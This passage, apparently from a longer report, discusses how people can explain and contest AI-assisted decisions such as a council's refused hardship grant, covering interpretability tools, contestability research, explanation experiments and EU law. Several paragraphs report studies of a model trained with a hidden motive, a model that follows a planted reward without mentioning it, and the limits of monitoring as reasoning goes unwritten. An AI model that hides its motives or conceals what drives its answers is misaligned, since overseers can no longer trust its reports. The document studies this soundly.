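*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a technique that takes less computation and lists single words for concepts the model is poised to express, even if it never writes them. For the hardship letter, it might list "support" or "wages" at the point where the model is about to recommend refusal. In work they describe as preliminary, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) improved the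 lens by discarding readings from parts of the data that gave noisy results. A list of words would suggest what to investigate, but "support" could appear whether the model represented her as having support or as lacking it.

### Do the tools agree with each other, and with known causes?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their tool's sentences with learned features and generally found strong agreement, though the comparison was imprecise because the sentences tended to be more specific than the features. Such agreement confirms the topic of a sentence but not the reason it gives. For the hardship letter, a feature for family support would be consistent with a sentence saying that the model counted the loan as support and with one saying that it didn't.

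The tools also gave consistent results in the arithmetic case. The translated text suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance and gone back to that answer, and the attribution graph supported this. The text mentioned deception too, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore took the mention as a sign that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive, though someone else might have read the same text as evidence of a lie.

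Tests in which researchers already know the cause are more convincing. In one such planted-cue test, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the tool's text did. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number, so the formula was responsible for the even ones. When the researchers edited the tool's text to describe a penalty and used the difference between the two versions to adjust the model's activations, odd answers became more common.

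Adjustments of this kind don't always work. In the rhyming example, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text to steer the model towards a new rhyme, but succeeded only about half the time. The text evidently had some connection with what the model was about to write, but it did not capture the whole plan.

A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model had dozens of strange habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and an AI auditor had to identify the single motive behind them. Anthropic reports that the auditor, without access to the training data, succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the translation tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still missed a deliberately planted motive in at least 85% of attempts.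 Explaining one refusal may be easier than finding a motive behind dozens of habits, but none of these tests involved explaining a decision about a real applicant.

In an update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now uses tools that translate internal activity into text as part of its monitoring, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team turned away from complete explanation partly because it needs to investigate unwanted behaviour now. It also expects written reasoning to become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An ombudsman who relies on written reasoning may therefore learn less from it as models improve, while the tools that translate internal activity are still too unreliable to replace it.

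### What a council can do with a rented model

A council that rents a model can't see its weights, so it can't run a sparse autoencoder, trace a circuit or translate the model's internal state. The developer could do this, but it would need the woman's letter, the exact prompt and the same version of the model, and the council might need a legal basis for sharing her personal details. Lindsey's team carries out such investigations after serious incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, but a developer seems unlikely to assign researchers to a refused grant of £600.

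The council would have more options if it ran an open-weight model on its own computers. Anthropic has released code and trained translation tools for several open models, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey have published their improved lens with a demonstration on an open Qwen model. The council would still need someone who could use these tools and recognise when their output was false. The council also couldn't use a rented model for the decision and an open one for the explanation, because the explanation would describe a different model from the one that recommended refusal.

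Any deployer that has kept the letter and the prompt can run tests that only change the input. At a penny a run, the official could run the full letter, the version without A and the version without B 200 times each for about £6. He could then write to the woman: "The model recommended refusing your application in 90% of runs. When we deleted the sentence about your brother's loan, this fell to 40%. When we deleted only the sentence about your working hours, it fell to 50%. We refuse applications at 60%, so we would have granted yours if either sentence had been left out."

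## What information lets a person overturn a wrong decision

After his tests, the official could truthfully tell the woman that she would have received the grant if she had left out either her brother's loan or her reduced hours. This doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that common explanation tools share this limit. It proposes three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision: equally good models disagree about the person, the office has a fact about her wrong, or it ignored a fact that would have changed the result. The OECD asks for information that enables a challenge but doesn't set a minimum for what must be provided, and this list could serve as one.

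### What makes a decision wrong

For the hardship grant, let *y* be 1 if applicant *i* really is in hardship as the council defines it, and 0 if she isn't. The normatively correct decision is

$$d^*(i) = y^{(i)}$$

where 1 means paying the grant and 0 means refusing it. "Normative" refers here to the council's own aim, which could be a bad one.

The council can't observe hardship directly. It has facts such as income and arrears, which make hardship more or less likely. Let *x* be the true facts about an applicant, *p*(*x*) the true probability that someone with those facts is in hardship, and *τ* (tau) the probability above which the council is willing to pay. The epistemically correct decision, meaning the one that the facts support, is

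$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the council raises the threshold, it pays fewer people who don't need the money but refuses more people who do. Where to set the threshold is an ethical choice that the council can't leave to a model.

In practice the council has only a model's estimate of the probability, *p̂*, and the facts in its file, *x̃*, which may contain mistakes. Its actual decision is

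$$\hat d(\tilde x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the threshold is 50% and correct information about the woman makes hardship 70% likely. The file wrongly records regular support from her family, so the model estimates 40% and the council refuses. She can contest the refusal on epistemic grounds because the correct information supports a grant. If she really is in hardship, the refusal is also normatively wrong. The two standards can conflict. Correct information about another applicant might make hardship only 30% likely even though he is in hardship. Refusing him would be epistemically correct but normatively wrong.

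Both standards hold the council to its own principles. Freiesleben and colleagues see this as an advantage because most disputes over automated decisions end in negotiation, and an office can't easily dismiss a complaint based on its own rules. But this doesn't help someone who objects to the rules themselves. In the humanities grants case, a grantee who could argue only that ChatGPT's DEI label was wrong would have had no grounds for complaint if the label was right. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds such as discrimination, but they leave those aside.

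### An error in a similar case

People often test an explanation against a rule of thumb, such as that similar people should get similar results. The woman's letter describes almost the same situation with or without the sentence about her hours, yet the council would refuse one version and grant the other. If both versions deserve the same answer, one of those decisions is wrong, but it might be the grant rather than the refusal.

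Freiesleben and colleagues demonstrate this with a small artificial model. To apply it to the grant, let *x* be a single measure of need between 0 and 1, and suppose the true probability of hardship equals *x*. The council pays when its model estimates a probability above 0.5, but the model is badly wrong. It estimates 2*x* when need is below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* otherwise. An applicant with a need of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused. A counterfactual explanation could be that she would have received the grant with a need of 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52. That grant would be a mistake, since the true probability there is only 0.26, and the council was correct to refuse her.

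The same model shows the limits of LIME, the attribution tool described earlier. Once need exceeds 0.5, the model's estimate absurdly falls as need rises, and LIME would report this accurately. Yet an applicant with a need of 0.60 still gets an estimate of 0.80 and a grant that she should have. The paper reaches a similar conclusion about anchors, which are small sets of facts that almost always lead the model to the same result, whatever the other facts are. An anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb shows only that the model decides some similar case wrongly.

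Using a set of German credit records, the researchers found an applicant whom their model rejected for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted for a loan of 1,382. It is hard to see why a larger loan would be safer. The researchers had deliberately used an overfitted model, one that follows accidental patterns in its training data. It was right in 68% of test cases, slightly less often than if it had approved everyone.

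The mathematics is sound, but it only means that such an oddity is not proof. An official who learned that asking for 38 more would have reversed a rejection should still re-examine the case.

### When equally good models disagree

Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random seed that sets its starting point. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which is called predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues require the models to come from the same selection process and data, so that the office has no reason to trust one more than another.

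Suppose the council trains 20 such models to assess hardship, and 13 would refuse the woman while 7 would pay her. If refusal is correct, 7 of the 20 are wrong about her. If payment is correct, 13 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her. In general,

$$P(\text{wrong}) \;\geq\; \min\{P(\text{grant}),\, P(\text{refuse})\}$$

provided that the recorded facts are accurate. The probabilities refer to a random choice among all the models that the process could have produced. A sample of 20 gives only an estimate, which tends to be slightly too low. The researchers want the office to draw the sample without looking at the applicant's facts, which would also stop it from picking models that agree with its decision.

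This minimum is a poor guide for an individual applicant. If 19 of the 20 models would pay her and the council happened to use the one that refuses, the minimum is only 5%, although she has a very strong complaint. She should ask how many of the models would have paid her. The minimum also can't exceed 50%, so it never shows that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. If all 20 models learned the same mistake from past decisions, the minimum is zero.

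The main reason to reverse the refusal is therefore that it was arbitrary. A council has no adequate reason for refusing her if it can't justify using this model instead of an equally good one that would have led to her being paid. That doesn't prove she qualifies, so a new decision by a person may be a better remedy than an automatic grant.

### Rerunning, rewording and replacing a language model

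The paper's examples use fixed lists of facts, such as a bank's records, so applying this argument to language models requires some inference. The council could rerun the same model, reword the prompt or use another model, and each would test something different.

The proof of the minimum chance of error also applies to repeated runs of one model, even though the weights stay the same, because it requires only that a yes-or-no question have one correct answer. If a model recommends refusal in 69% of runs and approval in 31%, a single run has at least a 31% chance of being wrong. The complaint about arbitrariness is stronger here, since an office might have a reason to prefer one model over another but can't have a reason to prefer one random draw over another.

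How often this would help depends on the kind of decision. In the experiment on CVs by Ul Haq and colleagues, the "fit" and "not fit" labels seldom changed between runs, but places on the shortlists often did. If the council decides from 200 runs, it largely removes this ground for challenge, because another 200 would give nearly the same share. That share still isn't the probability that the applicant is in hardship, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

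Rewording the prompt tests whether the answer depends on wording that the official probably chose without comparing alternatives. "Should the council approve this application?" and "Should the council refuse this application?" are two ways of asking the same question, so if the model answers them inconsistently, the applicant has a good argument against the decision. This works only if both prompts state the council's rules fairly and do equally well on past cases. For example, removing "at all" from Fox's prompt about DEI would have made ChatGPT apply a stricter test, so a different answer would not have shown that it was unreliable.

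The applicant's wording may also affect the decision, as a formal tone did with loan approvals. Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that the quality of legal arguments could sway every major model they tested (*Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*, Scottish Legal News). That is only partly a fault, because a better argument ought to persuade a judge. But if a more polished letter with the same facts and arguments changes the result, the model has relied on something that the council's rules don't mention.

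Using another developer's model comes closest to predictive multiplicity, but it doesn't meet the paper's definition because the models have different training. The applicant would need evidence that the second model is as good at this task as the first. Suppose the council had tested five models on 200 old applications and found them equally accurate, and three of them would have approved her grant. She would then have a serious case. Running her letter through each model 200 times would cost £10 at a penny a run. If she instead pasted her letter into a free chatbot and it approved the grant, the council could fairly ask why that result should count.

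### Wrong facts and missing evidence

A mistake in the record gives an applicant a more direct argument. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the model is correct and the true facts would reverse its result, the actual decision is epistemically wrong. The office can reject this conclusion only by questioning its own model. To find such mistakes, people need to see the facts the office used. The researchers also want people to be able to run the model on a limited number of corrected versions of those facts.

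This works well when the file has an entry such as "regular family support: yes". The woman sends the loan agreement, the council changes the entry to "no", and the model recommends a grant. With a language model, the official would again need to run each version many times.

If the model reads the letter directly, there may be no entry to correct. The official could have pasted in every word accurately, and the model could still have mistaken a £400 loan for regular support. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the model is correct. The misreading would show up as a wrong entry under the compromise described earlier, in which the woman checks the facts that the model extracts.

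An applicant may also have evidence that the office never considered. Suppose the council looked only at income, children, arrears and family support, and the woman's landlord has since given her two weeks to leave. Freiesleben and colleagues call such evidence overruling if adding it changes the epistemically correct decision. They rely on Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. One of their examples is a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts of her essay.

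They also prove that extra evidence can't increase the expected number of normatively wrong decisions if the decision-maker uses it perfectly, because such a decision-maker could always ignore it and do no worse than before. Language models don't use evidence perfectly. In the planted-cue experiments, an irrelevant remark about a professor's opinion changed some of their answers, so adding a document to the file could make a decision worse.

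A language model can read an eviction notice without retraining, whereas a scorecard has no place to enter one. It is probably safest for a person to judge whether the notice should change the result. The applicant then has to explain why her new evidence matters. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation and think an office should be most willing to listen when its model is inaccurate or uncertain about her.

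### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are also pessimistic about counterfactuals, but they set a lower standard for contesting a decision. They distinguish information that is enough to trigger a review from information that is enough to overturn the decision, and they consider a decision contestable if the person can show a serious possibility of error. The oddity in the German credit records would probably meet this standard, although it doesn't prove that the rejection was wrong.

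Counterfactuals are most powerful in cases of discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have been interviewed had he been white, he has evidence about his own case, not just a similar one. His complaint is that race affected the decision, so the employer can't answer it by showing he was a weak candidate. Huang and Grote think this counterfactual may be enough by itself to contest the rejection.

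In other cases, a person needs more information to overturn the decision. Employers rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skilled service jobs because of his personality test results. Even if he could show that a better result would have got him an interview, he would still have to show that his illness had affected the result and had little to do with the work.

An applicant also needs to receive the right counterfactual. A system might reject a woman from an ethnic minority who would have succeeded only if she had been both white and a man, so checking race and sex separately would miss the discrimination. There are three combinations to check with two attributes and 1,023 with ten. The employer also has a reason to choose a harmless counterfactual, such as "if you had had a PhD", which may be true but doesn't help her contest the decision.

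Huang and Grote describe a man whom a hospital's model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that his risk would not have been high if he weren't vegan. This explanation makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him.

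His diagnosis is what the other paper calls overruling evidence, and the counterfactual showed him that he should mention it. Similarly, if the woman learned that her brother's loan affected the result, she wouldn't have proof that the refusal was wrong, but she would know to send the agreement that requires her to repay him. Explanation tools are therefore more useful for a challenge than Freiesleben and colleagues' results might suggest, as long as someone can act on the information.

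Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own choosing. The number of questions would need a limit, because too many answers could allow someone to copy the model or infer private information from it. They also suggest that a case worker with legal and statistical knowledge help people choose. Their proposal closely resembles the access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. For the hardship grant, five questions at 200 runs each would cost £10, and the case worker's time would probably cost more.

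To catch wrong facts, Huang and Grote prefer showing people their records and asking them to confirm the contents, which is simpler than giving counterfactuals. A bank that has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant could give her dozens of counterfactuals that never reveal the mistake, but she would find it at once if the bank asked her to confirm her record.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

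Philosophers disagree about whether people have a right to such information. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh bases this right on "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to look after their own interests when dealing with institutions. People need to understand the rules to plan ahead and past decisions to contest mistakes, so an applicant who is told only "refused" cannot do either.

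Critics think a right to explanation demands too much. Huang and Grote report that Taylor (2024) and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) object to the openness it would require, which is far more than people currently expect from businesses, public policy or even good scientific practice. Holding algorithms to a higher standard than human decision-makers could also make institutions worse. Karlan and Kugelberg conclude that there is no right to explanation. Taylor adds that explanations of algorithms may miss the context or fail to identify what made the difference, and would rather assess these systems' effects on society.

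The objection about double standards is stronger for some decisions than for others. An employer that reads 500 CVs by hand rarely explains each rejection, so a rule that requires explanations only when it uses software needs a justification. A public body often has to give reasons whether or not it uses software. If a council official would have had to explain a refusal, asking for the reason behind the model's recommendation isn't a new kind of demand. Asking for a complete account of what happened inside the model would be a new demand, since nobody can give such an account of an official's brain.

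Taylor's doubts about accuracy fit the experiments in which models' self-explanations often left out the planted cue that had changed the answer. Her alternative, assessing the whole system, would also find patterns that no individual could. For example, it took thousands of applications to show that a formal tone helped people get loans. But such an assessment wouldn't get the woman her £600. As Huang and Grote point out, even if a model is right 95% of the time, a person still has to show that she is in the 5% it gets wrong. They object that the critics' proposals remove individuals' agency, though they leave open how much of a burden a right to explanation can justify.

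*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) compares ways of answering that question. One is the legal scholar Richard Posner's economic view that a procedure should minimise the combined cost of mistakes and of running it. Suppose the council refuses 1,000 people a year, 50 of them wrongly, and spends £20 per refusal on providing evidence. If the evidence helps 20 of the 50 get their £600, they gain £12,000 in total and the council spends £20,000. By Posner's measure, the evidence isn't worth providing unless wrongful refusals have further costs, such as evictions.

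The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a person whom the law favours has a right to win even if society as a whole loses by it, so the £8,000 difference wouldn't settle the matter for him. Other theories also value the chance to contest a decision as a form of respect, whether or not the person wins. An explanation can make someone feel respected without helping her find a mistake, so it is important to know how explanations affect the people who receive them.

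### Trust, confidence and appeals

In a study by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, 859 adults in the UK imagined receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports the results on seven-point scales.

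Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The average intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. In the study, feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

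Fewer appeals would save time and money if the rulings were right, but would leave injustices in place if they were wrong. The reported results don't separate right rulings from wrong ones. They also measure only what people said they would do about an imaginary case, and someone facing a real loss might appeal regardless of the court's explanation.

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues tested whether people could recognise wrong decisions. For *Credit where credit is due* (2025), published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, they showed 8,860 UK adults five decisions on credit applications and paid them for each correct judgement. Two decisions were right and three were wrongful rejections. One rejection relied on a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. Another gave too much weight to a real debt collection account and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third,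 the algorithm ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Every participant received an explanation. The comparison group saw all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and the averages for past applicants. A second group saw only the factors the algorithm had used, with the importance and direction of each. A third saw a combination of the two, and a fourth saw that combination plus the exact decision rule. The table gives the comparison group's results and the other groups' differences from them in percentage points.

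| Result | All the data | Factors used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged all five decisions correctly, on average | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the rejection based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the rejection that overused one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the rejection that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

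People who learned more about the algorithm's logic felt more confident but were worse at recognising faulty logic. Belton and colleagues suggest that stating a rule may lead people to check whether the lender followed it rather than whether the rule makes sense. They call this speculative, since the experiment wasn't designed to find the cause.

The explanations were accurate, because the researchers had built the algorithm as a simple decision tree. Accuracy therefore isn't enough to make an explanation useful for challenging a decision. But more than nine in ten people in every group noticed the wrong data, which supports the case for showing applicants their records, though this was also the easiest mistake to check. To spot the other two mistakes, participants had to disagree with the algorithm's judgement of risk, and the researchers used their own simplified model to decide which answers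 were correct.

### Explanation as a sedative

Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, argues that explanations can falsely reassure people while giving them little that helps them contest a decision. He criticises European data protection law after a 2025 court judgment, but the criticism applies more widely. The organisation that made the decision writes the explanation, chooses what to include, and has an interest in avoiding blame. Metikoš also objects that the law gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one.

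The Dublin study supports the claim that explanations calm people. A general account of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93-point drop from an account of how it had reached its recommendation. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that general information gives a litigant little to use against a particular ruling. Explanations can evidently calm people without giving them much that would help with an appeal.

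The credit experiment comes closer to showing harm, because people who saw more of the algorithm's logic left more wrongful rejections unchallenged. But every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show that explaining is worse than not explaining. It also counts against the claim that all explanations discourage people from challenging decisions, since a plain list of the data worked best overall. That criticism applies much more to explanations of a model's logic than to disclosure of the facts the model used.

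Metikoš recognises that people can value a fair procedure even when it doesn't change the result, but he warns that this makes them easier to manipulate. His proposed remedies include using models simple enough to explain faithfully and giving critical outsiders as much access as possible. The credit experiment casts doubt on the first remedy, because its algorithm was simple and the participants who saw its exact rule were the worst at judging the decisions. An experienced adviser might have used the same rule to show that the lender had ignored an income of £280,000, so simple models may help most when applicants can also get help from someone like the case worker Huang and Grote propose.

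Neither experiment involved a language model or a decision about the participants' own lives. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research in the UK, found no study of how people are affected when AI helps to handle or decide their legal matters.

The council could run its own small test by sending half of its refused applicants the model's stated reason and the other half a list of the facts used in the decision, with an invitation to correct them or send new evidence. A case worker who didn't know which letter each person had received would then decide a random sample of the cases again, including those of people who hadn't appealed. If more of the wrongly refused people in the first group had accepted their refusals, the council would have evidence that the model's reason was discouraging people from claiming money they were owed.

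## European Union law: the Dun & Bradstreet judgment and the AI Act

Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has given people a right to an explanation when a computer makes an important decision about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this entitled anyone to more than a general description of the system. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in Dun & Bradstreet, a case about a €10-a-month phone contract, that the right also covers the individual result. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains another right to explanation, which extends to decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. People probably cannot use that right before December 2027.

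EU law doesn't bind the council in the hardship example, because the council is British. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended it in 2025. To see what EU law would give the applicant, suppose she lives in Ireland and an Irish council has refused her €600.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose from a mobile phone operator's refusal to sign or extend a contract with a woman referred to as CK. The contract required a payment of €10 a month, and the operator considered her too great a risk based on an automated rating by Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells credit assessments. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected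 it from having to tell her more than it already had.

It had told her a score and stated that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company gave each fact a value out of 100 and took the average, and that CK got 80 for her age, 70 for her sex and 15 for her address. Her score would be

$$\frac{80 + 70 + 15}{3} = 55$$

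If the operator required at least 60, her address was the main reason she did not get the contract, but she could not have worked this out from the statement about equal weights.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough for CK to understand how it had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the company sent her nothing more. Vienna City Council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, rejected her application for enforcement because it thought the company had already complied. She then sued in Vienna's administrative court.

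That court saw clear signs that the company's information was false. The score CK had received indicated very good credit, yet the operator had refused her because of a bad assessment. The court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this CK could demand, whether she had to be able to verify the explanation, and how to treat trade secrets and other people's data.

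### What "actually applied" requires

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that a computer makes alone, if these have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people obtain the data that an organisation holds about them and, for automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

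The Court of Justice read Article 15 in the light of Article 22. The main purpose of the information is to let people contest a decision, which they cannot properly do without understanding the reasons for it. CK could therefore require the company to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't follow it. The judges added that the complexity of a system does not relieve an organisation of the duty to explain. The OECD asks for an explanation only "where feasible and useful", but a company in Dun & Bradstreet's position cannot rely on that qualification.

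For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to give the person a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. In the invented example, the company could tell CK that an address worth 30 points would have brought her up to 60. If men get 85 points for their sex, the company could also truthfully say that a man with her age and address would have got the contract, which would give her grounds to complain of discrimination. The Court did not say who chooses which true explanation to give, so the company could still give only the one about her address.

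The Court made accuracy part of the duty by asking for the principles *actually* applied. If the Vienna court confirmed that the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score CK had received, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference. Metikoš's objection that the law gives no right to an accurate explanation is therefore too strong, though he has identified a real weakness. The Court did not adopt the expert's list or hold that CK must be able to check the explanation herself. She had grounds for suspicion only because a good score would not normally lead to a refusal. A false explanation consistent with the refusal would have been much harder to detect.

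People are in a better position when the problem is a wrong fact. The Court confirmed that the general right of access in Article 15 exists partly so that people can check whether data about them is correct. The right covers data the organisation has generated itself, such as CK's credit profile, and applies whether or not the decision was automated.

### Trade secrets

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known or easily available in its field, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An Austrian statute generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret.

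The Court ruled that a country cannot decide the matter in advance like this. An organisation that considers part of an explanation secret, or says that it contains other people's data, must hand that part to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see, but secrecy should not lead to a refusal of all information.

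An independent person can then check the explanation even if CK never sees the formula. A judge could, for example, recalculate her score or compare it with the other scores the expert wanted. The law firm A&O Shearman's commentary, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, objects that the procedure burdens regulators and leaves open when and how companies should consult them. The procedure is also likely to be slow, since CK's case went back to Vienna more than five years after an Austrian court had first ruled in her favour.

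Secrecy should be a smaller obstacle for the hardship grant. The council's prompt has no obvious commercial value, so it probably isn't a trade secret, although a contractor that sold the same prompt to forty councils might argue that it is. The model's weights are very probably a trade secret, but a judge could do little with them. The judge could better check the council's explanation by having someone rerun the letter.

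### When an official signs the decision

CK's right to an explanation of the logic depended on the decision being automated. The council would argue that its decision was not automated because an official signed it. The Court of Justice had considered a similar argument in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a customer a loan after receiving a poor score, and the agency argued that it only calculated scores while the bank made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would owe the customer no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score whose logic it did not know.

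That case involved two organisations, whereas the council both runs the model and signs the letter. The council's position depends on whether the official really takes part in the decision. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which the Court also relied on in CK's case, the person involved should have the authority and competence to change the result, and their involvement should be more than a token gesture. Figures on how often the official departed from the model's recommendation would help to settle this. If he did so in 20 of the last 100 cases, he was evidently making some decisions himself. If he never did, the council would be in much the same position as the US government in the humanities case, which could not name one grant that Fox had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT.

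If the refusal did count as automated, the council would need a law that authorised automated refusals and protected applicants, because it could hardly rely on a contract or on the consent of someone who needs the money. Without such a law, the refusal would be unlawful however well the council explained it.

### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

Article 86 matters when an official makes the decision, because it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of certain AI systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission publishes the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

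The systems covered are those on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supplies. The list includes recruitment, university admissions, credit scoring, asylum claims and eligibility for essential public benefits. The preamble includes social and housing assistance among these benefits, so a grant for someone two months behind with her rent probably qualifies.

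The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The council could write that a language model read the application and recommended refusal, that an official reviewed the case and agreed, and that the council refused because it counted the brother's loan as support. The applicant would learn about the model, which her first letter did not mention, and would have a stated reason she could dispute. She might not learn why the model recommended refusal, because the council could treat the official's reasons as the main elements.

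| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Based on an AI system's output, even if a person decides |
| Systems covered | Any | High-risk uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| What the person can learn | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
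| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the data (the controller) | The deployer |
| Usable today | Yes | Doubtful |

EU or national law can make exceptions to Article 86. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so the GDPR comes first for fully automated decisions. If the council avoids the GDPR duty by relying on its official's involvement, the same argument helps the applicant by bringing the decision within Article 86.

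A system on the list is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. This exception might cover the compromise described earlier, in which a language model extracts the facts from the letter and a scorecard determines the outcome. That arrangement would be better for the applicant, but she could lose her right under Article 86. The GDPR would still cover the decision if nobody reviewed the scorecard's result.

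### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Under the original AI Act, Article 86 and most of the rules on high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) from Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium, gave consumers that date. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay because technical standards were late and several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that would supervise the rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached agreement in May 2026. Their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July, six days before the original starting date.

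The amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended list of dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* makes no exception for it, so, read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as "high-risk", is in Section 1 of Chapter III and doesn't apply yet. The right in Article 86 concerns these high-risk systems, and for now no system legally belongs to that category.

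The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list exists whether or not Article 6(2) applies. A court might accept this, but the amended Article 111 would still be an obstacle. Under that article, if a high-risk system was in use before the high-risk rules apply, the Act covers its operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. Developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A council that introduced its model in 2026 could therefore argue that it owed her no explanation under Article 86 for almost four years.

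The council seems to have the better argument for now. That argument may weaken after December 2027, because developers replace their models every few months and a council that rents a model can't easily keep the design unchanged. Whether a new version counts as a significant change is unclear. The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to publish the final ones.

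The GDPR right applies today. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted on 1 July that these still had to go through the legislative process.

### Can the council state the principles its model applied?

Suppose the official signs whatever the model recommends, so that the GDPR duty applies, and the applicant asks how the council reached its decision. The council knows the procedure. It ran the model 200 times on her letter and the council's hardship rules, and refused the application because at least 60% of the runs recommended refusal. The principles are harder to state, because the prompt shows which rules the council told the model to apply but not whether the model applied them.

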